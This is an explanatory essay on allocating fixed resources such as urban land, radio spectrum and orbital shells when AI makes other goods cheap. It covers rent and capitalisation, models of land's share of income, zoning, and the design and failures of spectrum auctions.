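# How to allocate land, orbits and other fixed resources when AI makes most goods cheap

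## What is a fixed resource, and what must a rule for sharing it out decide?

A fixed resource is something useful whose quantity nobody can raise by adding labour, capital or technology. Examples include a plot in the middle of a city, a band of radio spectrum, and an orbital shell, which is the range of altitude and inclination that many satellites share in low Earth orbit. Factories can make more chairs if more people want them, but if more people want a shop on the main square, somebody goes without, and a procedure such as a sale, a queue, a draw or inheritance determines who. Economists often use the word "land" for all such things. Lars Doucet's *Does Georgism Work?*, a sympathetic examination of the nineteenth-century reformer Henry George and his proposal to tax land, uses the word for everything external to people and their products, including spectrum, minerals and orbits.

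Sharing out fixed resources has become a more pressing problem because artificial intelligence may make many other things cheap. Anton Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes economic history as a succession of bottlenecks. Before industry, land limited how many people an economy could support, and labour was plentiful. Industry made machines plentiful, labour became the bottleneck, and wages rose. AI and robots could make labour reproducible too, and things that nobody can reproduce may then become relatively more valuable. Whether land would become the main scarcity depends on conditions that economists dispute, but a society has to decide who holds it either way.

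### Three kinds of scarcity

Not everything in short supply is a fixed resource, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Physical scarcity comes from geography or physics. Doucet compared two empty lots for sale, one in central San Francisco at $865 a square foot and one in Gerlach, Nevada, at about half a cent a square foot. The ground itself explains very little of that gap. Buyers in San Francisco pay to be near jobs, customers and other people, and that nearness is something the lot's owner did not create and no factory can make. Builders can get more from a good site by putting a tower on it, and a new rail line can bring more sites within reach of the centre, but neither adds a second plot on the same corner.

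Legal scarcity comes from a rule. If a city forbids buildings over two storeys, flats there will be scarce and expensive even if robots can build towers very cheaply. The council could end much of the shortage by changing the rule. It may have good reasons not to, such as light, crowding or drains, but it has a choice, which it does not have with the corner plot. So it makes sense to ask why there are so few building permits before asking how to share them out.

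How many holders a radio band can have depends partly on physics and partly on the kind of right the regulator chooses to create. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio frequencies and satellites. Its *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1994), which set the general rules for American spectrum auctions, treats two applications as conflicting if granting one would rule out the other through harmful interference, which is a physical limit. But the order also lists services, such as amateur radio, in which users share channels and nobody holds an exclusive right. Applicants for these services cannot conflict, so there is nothing to auction.

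Temporary scarcity is a shortage that investment will end. Memory chips are an example in 2026, because companies can build more factories to make them. Samsung expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028, and was moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). The research firm TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Samsung benefits when customers fear a long shortage, which may help explain the disagreement.

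Connections to the electricity grid are slower to expand. Britain's energy regulator estimates that 315 data centre projects are waiting for 73 gigawatts of power, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026), while the country's total demand peaked at 45 gigawatts in 2025/26. Many of those projects will never be built. The danger in such a shortage is that rights granted under a temporary rule become permanent.

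A fixed quantity does not guarantee a lasting premium. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models a fixed stock of computing hardware in two ways. In the first, better technology gets more out of each chip while demand stays the same, and the income that chips earn from their scarcity falls from 64 to practically zero. In the second, the hardware puts a hard ceiling on output, people still want more than the ceiling allows, and that income rises from 446 to 607. These figures come from simulations and are not based on data, but the same logic applies to land and orbits, where a lasting premium depends on whether the limit still binds after technology improves.

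### Rent, and why prices move first

A resource's rent is the income it earns beyond what is needed to bring it into use. For land, that is what the bare site would fetch per year. If a shop lets for 250 a year and the building costs 150 a year in interest and upkeep, the site's rent is 100. The early nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo explained this rent by comparing the site with free land. If a central site brings a shopkeeper 100 a year more profit than free land at the edge of town, shopkeepers will bid against one another for it until the landlord gets the whole 100.

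Suppose somebody wants to buy the site outright, and money earns 5% elsewhere. Next year's 100 is worth 100/1.05, or about 95, today. The following year's is worth about 91, and so on for ever. The series adds up to 100/0.05 = 2,000. At that price the buyer earns 5%, the same as elsewhere. The California State Board of Equalization's *Lesson 15*, a course for people who value land for tax, uses the same division but adds the property tax rate to the interest rate, because a tax on the site lowers its price.

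If everyone expects the rent to grow, the price is higher. With a rent R, an interest rate r and expected growth g below r, the price is R/(r − g). At an interest rate of 5% and expected growth of 3% a year, a site that earns 100 this year sells for 100/(0.05 − 0.03) = 5,000, compared with 2,000 if no growth is expected. Economists call this capitalisation, meaning that the market builds expected future rents into today's price. The site's current rent is the same in both cases, so the whole increase comes from changed expectations. An expected abundance of other goods can therefore make land expensive well before any tenant pays more.

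The formula is sensitive to the assumed growth in rent. Growth of 4% instead of 3% would double the price to 10,000. If the 3% growth lasts only twenty years and the rent then stays flat, the price is a little over 2,900. This sensitivity helps explain why land prices are volatile, which Michigan State University's *Land Investments*, a textbook chapter, treats as one of the things that set land apart from other investments.

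American farmland shows the effect on a modest scale. The US Department of Agriculture's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026) puts average cropland at $6,020 an acre, up 3.3% in a year. Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026) reports that the average cash rent slipped by a dollar to $160 over the same year. Rent is therefore about 2.7% of the price, so a buyer who wants a 5% return must be counting on rent growth of about 2.3% a year. This estimate is rough, because the fields that farmers rent are not a random sample of all fields, and some buyers are paying for the chance to sell to a developer one day. Still, one farm lender attributed the steady prices to the "long-term earning potential of the land", the quantity that R/(r − g) estimates.

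However, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if people expected AI to bring very fast growth, real interest rates should rise a lot, because people who expect to be rich later save less now. If r rises to 8% in the example while g stays at 3%, the price returns to 2,000. Expected abundance raises the price of a site only to the extent that expected rent growth rises more than interest rates. A study excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Lower yields raise land prices, but they are not what one would see if investors had been expecting an AI boom, and those releases are no longer recent.

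Timing matters in designing a rule because whoever holds the site on the day expectations change gains 3,000. Someone who buys it the day after pays 5,000, earns 2% in rent and 3% in growth, and gets no windfall. A government that gives away a claim therefore gives away all the future rent people expect from it, and it cannot easily recover the money from later owners who paid full price.

### Five rules and four decisions

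An auction sells the resource to the highest bidder, so competing bids determine who gets it and at what price. The seller, often a government, collects the money. In 1994 the FCC argued for auctions on the grounds that a firm able to offer a new or much cheaper service can afford to pay more for the licence.

A lottery picks the winner at random from the eligible applicants. Winners usually pay little beyond the cost of applying, and may or may not be allowed to sell what they win.

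A land value tax is a recurring tax on the value of a site, excluding any buildings. Owners keep the site and pay part of its rent each year. In Doucet's example, a site sells for $10,000 and leases for $500 a year, so a tax that took the whole rent would be $500 a year.

Homesteading gives title to whoever first claims a resource and meets conditions of use, such as farming the plot for some years. Getting title depends more on speed and effort than on money. The queue for a grid connection works similarly.

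Grandfathering lets existing users keep their claims, usually at no charge, when a new rule takes effect. It tends to be combined with another rule, which then applies only to newcomers or to whatever is left over.

In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave a different list of ways to ration entry to the national parks, given that "there is only one Yosemite Valley": private sale, auction, merit, lottery and a queue. He wrote, "They are all objectionable." Hardin left out tax and grandfathering, perhaps because he was thinking about entry to a place that the public already owned.

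Anyone sharing out a fixed resource has to make four decisions: who gets it first, what they pay and when, how long the claim lasts, and whether the holder can sell it. The five rules address different decisions, so they aren't rivals, and none of them settles all four.

| Rule | Who gets it first | What they pay, and when | How long it lasts | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | The highest bidder | The winning bid, usually at the start | Open | Open |
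| Lottery | A random applicant | Little or nothing | Open | Open |
| Land value tax | Open (in practice, the present owner) | A charge every year | Open | Open |
| Homesteading | The first to claim and use it | Effort, and the cost of meeting the conditions | Usually for good, once the claimant meets the conditions | Open |
| Grandfathering | The existing user | Usually nothing | Open | Open |

Combining rules can fill the open cells. A city can auction a thirty-year lease instead of a permanent title, or draw lots for a site and then tax it. In the running example, a lottery winner who pays nothing receives a claim worth 2,000. A charge of 80 a year gives most of the rent to the public and leaves the winner 20 a year, so the claim is worth 400.

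Regulators already combine rules when a queue becomes unmanageable. Britain's energy regulator proposed, in Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), to charge data centres in the grid queue a commitment fee and require them to meet deadlines to keep their place. This would add a price and a time limit to first come, first served. Finland went further by changing the order of the queue. Data centres of 10 megawatts or more now go to the back unless they generate power locally, according to Udinmwen's *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (2026).

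Rules on resale need particular care because they change how much the first allocation matters. If holders can sell freely and cheaply, a licence that starts in the wrong hands should end up with somebody who can use it, and the first allocation mostly decides who profits from the resale. The FCC had seen cellular licences change hands in this way, and it pointed out that such sales often carry substantial costs. Many arguments about allocation depend on how large those costs are. Even a lottery does little damage to efficiency if they are small, but choosing the right first holder is worth considerable effort if they are large.

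### How to judge a rule

Four tests are enough to compare the rules, and a rule can pass one and fail another.

The most familiar test is whether the resource is put to good use. An empty plot in a city centre fails this test, as does a spectrum licence held by someone who never meant to build a network. The highest bidder may not make the best use of a resource, because bids depend on how much money bidders have as well as on what they would do with it.

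A rule must also decide who receives the rent. Two rules can assign the same site to the same firm but send the rent to different people. If the firm wins the site at auction, the public gets about 2,000, but if it keeps the site through grandfathering, its shareholders get that money.

Competing for the site also wastes resources, which economists call rent dissipation. Suppose ten applicants each have a one in ten chance of winning a prize worth 2,000. Each might sensibly spend up to 200 on lawyers, paperwork or getting there first, so together they could use up the prize's entire value. An auction payment is also a cost to the bidder, but it goes to the seller and can still be spent.

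The last test is whether officials can run the rule and whether it can survive politically. A tax on site values needs believable valuations every few years. A lottery needs a way to stop one applicant from entering many times. Any rule that takes something from existing holders has to withstand their efforts to repeal it.

The US Congress set goals close to the first three tests when it authorised spectrum auctions in 1993. They included efficient and intensive use of the spectrum, recovery of part of its value for the public, no unjust enrichment, and rapid deployment without administrative or judicial delays. Congress also asked the FCC to spread licences among small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups, which can conflict with selling each licence to the highest bidder.

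## Will land and orbits grow scarcer if AI makes most goods cheap?

Korinek's idea that land could return as the main bottleneck comes from a model he developed seven years earlier with the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz. The model shows how landowners could end up with most of the income in an economy full of cheap goods, and what would have to be true for that to happen. Economists disagree about those conditions.

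### From cheap machines to expensive land

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start with an economy that makes its output Y from capital K and labour. Machines can do whatever workers do, so total labour is human labour H plus machine labour M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Doubling both inputs doubles output. Employers compete for labour, so the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, and a machine earns the same as a person.

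Suppose output is the square root of capital times labour. With 100 units of capital and 100 workers, the economy produces 100. Each worker earns 0.5, so workers get 50 and the owners of capital get the other 50. Adding 44 machines that each do the work of one worker raises output to 120, but there is less capital per unit of labour, so the wage drops to about 0.42. The workers' income falls from 50 to about 42, about 18 is paid for the machines' work, and the owners of capital get 60.

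Korinek and Stiglitz prove that each small addition of machine labour shifts income from existing labour to capital. All output goes to wages or the return on capital. A new machine adds output equal to the wage and earns exactly that amount, so anything capital gains must come out of the pay of existing labour.

The loss can be temporary because people can make more capital. High returns attract investment, and once capital has also grown to 144, output is 144 and the wage is back at 0.5. Workers again earn 50, which buys as much as it did at the start. Their share of income has still fallen from a half to about 35%, and it approaches zero as machines multiply. The economy can keep growing just by adding more machines and capital.

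Investment can bring capital back into line with the growing number of machines, but it cannot increase the supply of land, so a squeeze on wages that would otherwise be temporary becomes permanent. In their third observation, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a fixed factor such as land eventually limits growth, that human wages fall in real terms, and that the factor's owners collect the rents. They add that a government could tax those rents without reducing the supply of land.

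They also consider the land people live on. Even if production needs no land and wages therefore hold up, workers still need homes, and so do the newly rich. If economic activity takes place in the centre of a city, the rich can outbid everyone else for homes near it, and workers move to the edge and spend longer commuting. Workers are then worse off, even though their pay still buys as many chairs and phones as before.

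The fall in wages is more open to dispute than the rise in rents. The model assumes that a machine replaces a person at the same rate in every task, though robots may be a thousand times better at some tasks and only twice as good at others. That would give people a comparative advantage in the second group. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives this as a reason to expect wages to rise once machines can do everything, just as Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone. But the essay allows that wages could fall to zero if something labour needs to work with is scarce, and land is an obvious candidate.

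### The number that decides it

Korinek and Stiglitz state their result for fixed factors that are "complementary", so it depends on how easily other inputs can replace those factors. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. For land, this is the percentage by which users raise the ratio of other inputs to land when land becomes 1% more expensive relative to those inputs. A developer who responds to a costly site by adding floors is substituting concrete and steel for land. The elasticity is above 1 if most users can substitute easily and below 1 if they can't.

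Take an economy where land earns 5% of income and everything else (labour, machines and capital) earns 95%. Everything else then grows tenfold while land stays the same. If the elasticity σ is constant, the ratio of land's share to the rest goes from 5/95 to

(5/95) × 10^((1 − σ)/σ)

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio rises tenfold to 0.53 and land's share becomes 0.53/1.53, or about 34%. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is −0.5, so the ratio drops to 0.017 and land's share to about 1.6%.

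The other results in the table follow from the same assumptions. The last column shows earnings per unit of the other inputs, such as an hour of work that a machine could also do.

| Elasticity | Land's share of income | Total output | Rent of a given plot | Pay per unit of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 6.9 times as large | 48 times as high | 52% lower |
| 1 | 5% | 8.9 times as large | 8.9 times as high | 11% lower |
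| 2 | 1.6% | 9.3 times as large | 3.1 times as high | 3% lower |

The plot's rent rises in every row of the table. Even where land's share of income collapses, rent triples in terms of goods. If "scarcer" means more expensive relative to goods such as chairs, land almost certainly gets scarcer. If it means harder to afford, the answer depends on the elasticity and on whose income is being considered. At an elasticity of 2, average income grows about three times as fast as rent over the whole change, so somebody with an average share of the gains can afford more land than before, but somebody living on wages alone can afford less, because wages have fallen by 3% while rent has tripled.

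The difference between the rows grows if growth continues. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can never exceed twenty times its starting level, however many machines there are, and landowners' share of it approaches 100%. With an elasticity of 2, growth never stops and pay never falls by more than about 5%. Korinek and Stiglitz's third observation fits the first case well but the second badly.

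Nobody knows the right elasticity for an economy that does not exist yet. Even the better-studied question of how well capital replaces labour took a lot of work to settle. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, relies on a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that the two are not close substitutes in the United States. Trammell expects AI to change that. The elasticity for land could change too, since it depends on engineering, transport and, as San Francisco shows, planning law.

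### What happened to land last time

Machines and capital also grew enormously during industrialisation, while the area of land stayed about the same, and land's share of income fell. *Malthus to Solow* (2002), by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, models how economies escaped their dependence on land. It reports that American farmland was worth about 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and about 9% in 1990. If farmland returned 5% a year throughout, its rent fell from roughly 4.4% of national income to under half a percent. In the model, land earns 30% of income in the earlier economy and nothing in the modern sector that replaces it.

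Substitution in the ordinary sense explains only part of that pattern, which looks like the bottom row of the table. Farmers used machinery and fertiliser to get more from each acre, but people also stopped wanting much more food once they had enough. They spent their extra income on things that need very little farmland, such as cars, radios and medical care, so the economy moved away from the product for which land was essential.

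Trammell expects something similar to happen with AI, for a reason that applies to most forecasts of scarcity. In an interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting what people would buy once goods became plentiful. The forecaster might have expected people to get enough yurts, yogurt and horses, then spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, they bought things that nobody in Mongolia at that time could have listed. If AI brings new products quickly enough, and they need little land, land's share could shrink again.

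The condition about land may not hold. A robot economy needs energy and room for factories, and Trammell accepts that land prices could eventually rise a lot if solar farms and automated factories spread across the world. Hansen and Prescott's figures also leave out cities, where most expensive land now is and where people pay for location.

### How much of a house is land?

Trammell and Patel are particularly sceptical about ordinary houses. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so little of the typical house's value comes from the land itself. Most comes from the building, which wears out and which robots could replace cheaply, and, in a city, from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they will have no use for a million family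 homes around Kansas City.

The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually the family home. If Trammell and Patel are right, rents could rise steeply on a few sites while most homeowners gain nothing. "Land" in the table is an average over plots whose values may move in opposite directions.

Cheap transport, like cheap building, would push down rents on central land. The shopkeeper's central site rents for 100 a year. If self-driving vans and drones let a shop at the edge of town serve the same customers and cut its disadvantage to 40 a year, the central rent falls to 40.

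However, the argument about nearness assumes that people live close together mainly to produce things. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects spending to move towards what Imas calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that buyers value more because a person is involved. Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more for a print by a person than for one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

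Imas and Trammell disagree about how large this sector could become. Trammell points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, although the rich have always spent more on them than the poor. Imas thinks performers are the wrong example and points instead to care, teaching, hospitality, therapy and local services, which already make up much of the economy. A machine can do a doctor's paperwork while patients keep paying for a person to tell them the diagnosis and support them. Imas grants that labour's share of income may fall, but claims it will remain substantial.

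Both views leave less spending for land, but they have different consequences for cities. Many of Imas's services happen in a particular place. *What will be scarce?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026), the opening of Imas's essay, uses Starbucks as its main example. The company increasingly automated its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and "the return of great seats" with getting customers to stay longer. Seats take up floor space, which is worth paying for only where there are customers nearby. If Imas is right about the relational sector, being near people could become more valuable.

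That is hard to reconcile with something else Imas said in the interview. Patel had argued that houses are valuable because they are close to other people, and that this would not be the main factor of production in future, apart from "relational stuff". Imas agreed and inferred that a tax on land would raise too little to pay for large social programmes. But Imas expects those relational services to grow. Some of them would not need a good location, since a therapist can work by video, but a café or a nursery would.

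### San Francisco and Seoul in 2026

Something like Korinek and Stiglitz's housing scenario has happened in San Francisco. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that the median price of a single-family home in the city rose 29% in a year. Kaufman runs a property company, but other reports are consistent with this account. *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (Ludden, 2026) describes rental bidding wars and fears that more residents will have to leave a city that earlier technology booms had already made too expensive for many. *'A million dollars over asking'* (Delouya, 2026) is named for the kind of bid that AI wealth has produced.

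According to Doucet, workers and investors newly rich from the AI chip boom are bidding up land in Seoul too. Doucet also cites the economist Adam Ozimek, who argues that land will be among the assets that gain value in the AI age.

These prices are weaker evidence about a world of cheap goods than they may seem, because a small change in expectations can raise a price by 29%. Under the formula R/(r − g), with the interest rate r at 5%, this happens when expected rent growth g rises from 3% to 3.45%, even if today's rent R stays the same. Expectations don't explain the whole boom, since San Francisco's rents are rising fast too, but the boom also depends on a few companies that could shrink.

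The city has plenty of labour-saving machines and money, but its economy still looks like one in which labour is scarce. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, grew from 940 staff at the end of 2024 to roughly 5,300 by late September 2026, according to Kaufman. In 2023 it had 160 people in a 17,000-square-foot building, and it has now taken nearly a million square feet in the Financial District. The company wants its people near one another and pays them enough to compete for the homes nearby. If AI did all of their work, fewer highly paid people would be looking for homes near the office, although the company's owners might still want to live there.

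Kaufman puts the office vacancy rate in the same city, one of the world's most expensive, at 26.8%, even after a recovery. Meanwhile, buyers compete for houses a few miles away. A physical shortage of land can't explain that difference on its own.

### Zoning and the price of permission

In *The Impact of Zoning on Housing Affordability* (2002), Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko proposed a way to separate the value of land from the value of permission to build on it. In an invented example, a house on a 5,000-square-foot lot sells for $800,000 and would cost $300,000 to build. The remaining $500,000, or $100 a square foot, is the price of the lot and permission to have a house on it. If an otherwise identical house with an extra 1,000 square feet of garden sells for only $10,000 more, buyers value additional land at $10 a square foot.

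In a free market these two figures should be close. If a garden were worth $10 a square foot as a garden and $100 as a building plot, its owner would sell part of it to a builder, and owners would keep selling until the difference disappeared. Glaeser and Gyourko attributed lasting differences to zoning and other limits on building. On that view, permission to build accounts for $90 of the $100 in this example. They found that houses in much of the United States cost about as much as it takes to build them, but that the two land figures were far apart in the expensive cities.

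The method probably overstates the case somewhat, because a strip of garden may be the wrong shape for a house, and a new household needs pipes, school places and road space that a larger lawn does not. Critics of the shortage explanation also blame other causes. Alvarado (2026), in *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101*, reports a dispute in San Francisco over how much a lack of housing contributes to rising rents and evictions.

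Where zoning is strict, the benefit of cheap construction goes to landowners. Suppose robots cut the cost of building the $800,000 house from $300,000 to $100,000. If the city allows no more houses than before, buyers compete for the same number of homes and the price stays near $800,000, so the value of the lot rises from $500,000 to about $700,000. This is a small example of Korinek and Stiglitz's result, except that the fixed factor here is the number of homes the council allows.

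Relaxing building rules would make homes cheaper, but it would not necessarily make land cheaper. Suppose a city allows two floors on a plot, and each floor earns 30 a year above the cost of building and running it. The site's rent is 60. The city then allows ten floors everywhere, and so many flats come on the market that each floor earns only 8. Tenants pay much less, but the site's rent rises to 80. So a city can make housing much cheaper by changing its rules and still have to decide who collects the rent from its best sites.

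Zoning also affects the elasticity. Building more on the same plot is the main way to substitute other things for urban land, and a height limit rules it out. A country with strict planning could end up near the top row of the table, and a neighbour with the same robots but looser planning near the bottom.

### Data centres in the desert and in orbit

AI's own demand for land is less tied to cities. *At the edges of the AI data center boom* (Goldman, 2025) describes developers' interest in the desert around Hassayampa Ranch, 50 miles west of Phoenix, where a few hundred people live. A data centre does not need passing trade, and there is a lot of empty land where a company could provide the electricity, cooling and fast data link it does need.

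The scarce plots are those that already have a large power connection. Much of the premium on them is for their place in the grid queue, and that premium should shrink as utilities build lines and power stations.

Orbital data centres would take this substitution further. A satellite in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time and needs neither farmland nor a place in the queue for a grid connection. AI firms are now filing for millions of satellites. Moving workloads to orbit reduces demand for land and power on the ground, which raises the elasticity for land. It also creates demand for orbital shells, whose capacity is limited by the need to avoid collisions.

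Cheap rockets and satellites would make a shell more likely to become the bottleneck, since they remove other reasons to leave it unfilled. But operators can also put computers in the desert, which limits what a slot in the shell is worth for computing. Suppose a unit of computing costs 100 a year in the desert and 90 in orbit, including launch and replacement. An operator would pay at most 10 a year for the slot. If land disputes and power shortages raise the cost on the ground to 130, the slot is worth up to 40. If new power stations lower it to 85, the slot is worth nothing for computing.

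Satellites that provide internet connections to ships, aircraft and remote villages have no such cheap alternative on the ground. For them, the rent of a shell depends more on how many satellites can safely share it. Better steering and debris removal could raise that number, much as taller buildings fit more floor space onto a city block. Operators could also move to other altitudes, but higher orbits add signal delay and lower ones require more fuel to counter drag.

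## What do auctions achieve, and where have they failed?

Governments have tested auctions of a fixed resource most thoroughly on radio spectrum. In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed selling broadcasting rights to the highest bidder, and the economist Ronald Coase made the full case in a 1959 article on the FCC. The US Congress authorised auctions only in 1993. Hazlett, in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, attributes part of the delay to regulators' interest in keeping influence over broadcasters.

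### Coase's case against hearings

In 1943 the US Supreme Court reasoned that the government had to control who used the airwaves because only so many stations can broadcast without interfering with one another. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that prices ration them without a commission. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) explain in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that his argument rests on separating what a licence allows from who gets it, which officials had treated as one question. A government can therefore define a licence as narrowly as it likes and still sell it.

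Coase also doubted that officials could pick the best use. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) opens with a passage listing rival claimants for a single frequency, including the police, a taxi firm, an oil company looking for deposits and a film studio keeping in touch with its stars. Without prices, an agency has no common unit for comparing these uses, and it cannot know what every firm knows about its own business.

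Coase proposed selling licences and also letting their holders trade rights over interference. Suppose one station could earn 30 more by raising its power, and the extra interference would cost its neighbour 20. A rule against interference would block the change and forgo a net gain of 10. If the neighbour owns the right to a clear signal, the first station can pay 25 for permission and both gain 5. Coase wrote that the aim of regulation should be "to maximize output", not to minimise interference. Auctions alone don't achieve this, because a government can auction a licence and still dictate the technology and the service. American mobile licences now leave those choices largely to the holder, but many broadcasting licences do not.

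Before auctions, the FCC held comparative hearings, in which applicants' lawyers and lobbyists argued over whose plans would serve the public best. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, notes that a hearing could take years and that one FCC commissioner likened the process to a medieval trial by ordeal. Discretion over valuable licences also gave politicians leverage. Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, pressed the heads of the television networks for friendlier coverage. Hazlett and colleagues quote his 1970 memo, which described them as "very much afraid of us". Congress let the FCC replace hearings with lotteries in the early 1980s, and turned to auctions when the lotteries also went badly.

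### Why honest bids pay in a second-price auction

An auction gives a licence to the firm that values it most only if the bids reflect what the licence is worth to each bidder. Bids usually don't reflect this when the winner pays its own bid, because a firm that values a licence at 100 gains nothing by winning it for 100. The firm bids less, by an amount that depends on its guess about its rivals. If it guesses wrong, it can lose to a firm that values the licence less.

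In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a firm and the best rival bid is 95. If the firm bids 100, it wins, pays 95 and gains 5. If it bids 90, it loses the licence and the gain. Bidding less can't lower the price it pays, because the rival's bid sets that price. Now suppose the best rival bid is 105. If the firm bids 100, it loses the auction and pays nothing. If it bids 110, it wins but pays 105, a loss of 5. Whatever its rivals bid, the firm can't do better than bid its true value, so it doesn't need to study them.

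The result is nearly the same as in an open auction where the price climbs until one bidder remains. But the argument assumes that each firm knows what the item is worth to it without learning from others' bids, and that this value does not depend on what else the firm wins. New Zealand's first spectrum sales violated the second assumption.

In 1990 the government sold seven nearly identical national television licences in seven separate second-price auctions, all held at the same time by sealed bid. Milgrom reproduces the results, in New Zealand dollars:

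| Winner | Licences won | Winning bid | Price paid per licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | From 1.12 million to 2.37 million | 401,000 |
| United Christian Broadcast | 7 | About 685,000 | 401,000 |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 6 | 401,000 | 100,000 |
| BCL | 4 | About 255,000 | 200,000 |

The Totalisator Agency Board, a betting agency, bid 401,000 on six of the seven licences and won one. A bid of about 255,000 won licence 4, the one the agency skipped. A bidder that wanted two licences could not know which to bid on, or whether bidding on all seven would win it too many.

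The prices upset the public more. In other lots, a firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6, and one that bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000. The sales raised NZ$36 million, while consultants had projected NZ$250 million. McAfee concludes in *Auction Design for the Real World* that a seller expecting little competition should set a reserve price, a minimum below which it will not sell. The government instead switched to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. These do not guarantee more money, but the public cannot see how much more the winner would have paid.

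A low price does not prove that the wrong firm won, since the firm that paid NZ$6 was still the highest bidder. Revenue may also have fallen short more because the forecast was too high than because of the auction format. *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* (Crandall 1998) found that New Zealand's second-price sales of cellular licences fetched prices very similar to American ones, after adjusting for population. The worse defect was that bidders had to guess how to bid on interchangeable licences.

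### The FCC's auction, round by round

When licences are sold one after another, bidders also have to guess what the later ones will sell for. McAfee gives the example of seven similar satellite transponders that RCA auctioned in sequence in 1981. The first buyer paid $14.4 million and the sixth $10.7 million. The first buyer sued, and the FCC threw out the results.

For its first licence sales in 1994, the FCC chose the simultaneous ascending auction, a design based on a proposal by the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson and a similar one by Preston McAfee. All the licences are on sale at once. Each round, bidders submit secret bids on as many licences as they like. The FCC then posts the highest bid on each licence and the minimum for the next round, typically 5 or 10% higher. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids.

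Take two equivalent licences, A and B, and three firms that each want one. Red values a licence at 100, Blue at 80 and Green at 60. Bids start at 40 and rise in steps of 10.

| Round | New bids | Highest bids after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red and Green bid 40 on A; Blue bids 40 on B | A: Red, 40 (by a draw); B: Blue, 40 |
| 2 | Green bids 50 on A | A: Green, 50; B: Blue, 40 |
| 3 | Red bids 50 on B | A: Green, 50; B: Red, 50 |
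| 4 | Blue bids 60 on A | A: Blue, 60; B: Red, 50 |
| 5 | None | Blue wins A at 60; Red wins B at 50 |

Green stops bidding because a licence would now cost as much as it is worth to Green. The two firms with the highest values win, and the prices end up one bidding step apart because a firm outbid on one licence can switch to the cheaper one.

However, every firm would rather wait and see what the others will pay, and if they all wait, the auction stalls. Milgrom and Wilson solved this with the activity rule. Before the sale, each bidder pays a deposit that entitles it to bid on a certain number of licences. To keep that entitlement, it must be active on a set share of them each round, either by making a new bid or by holding the highest bid. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, in *The Greatest Auction in History*, report that the early auctions raised this share over three stages, from 33% to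 67% to 100%. A bidder entitled to 12 licences had to be active on four in the first stage and eight in the second. If it was active on only six in the second stage, its entitlement dropped to nine.

The share of its allowed licences that a bidder must bid on has to rise during the auction. At 33%, a bidder can keep the right to bid on three times as many licences as it is bidding on, so prices stall while demand still far exceeds supply. The FCC didn't start at 100% because bidders then find it hard to move from one group of licences to another.

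Larger price steps also shorten an auction, with little loss of efficiency. The item can go to the wrong bidder only when the two highest values are less than a step apart, and the loss is then less than a step. Halving the step therefore halves both the chance of a mistake and its size, but roughly doubles the length of the auction. Milgrom used this argument to defend steps as large as 10%, which reduce efficiency by about 1%.

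### When two licences are worth more than their sum

The design works best when licences are substitutes. But many are complements, because a network that covers adjoining regions can offer customers uninterrupted service. Suppose a firm, Wide, values two adjoining licences at 100 together but only 20 each alone, and two local firms each want one.

Once prices pass 20, Wide risks a loss. Suppose the local firm bidding on the first licence drops out at 35 and Wide wins it. If Wide stops there, it has paid 35 for a licence worth 20 and loses 15. Winning the second licence would add 80, so Wide keeps bidding on it up to 80. If the other local firm drops out at 70, Wide pays 105 for both licences and loses 5. If that firm is willing to bid up to 90, Wide stops at 80 and loses 15.

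Economists call this the exposure problem. A cautious bidder can avoid it by never bidding above 20 for a licence, but the licences could then go to local firms that value them at 25 each. Their total value would be 50 instead of 100.

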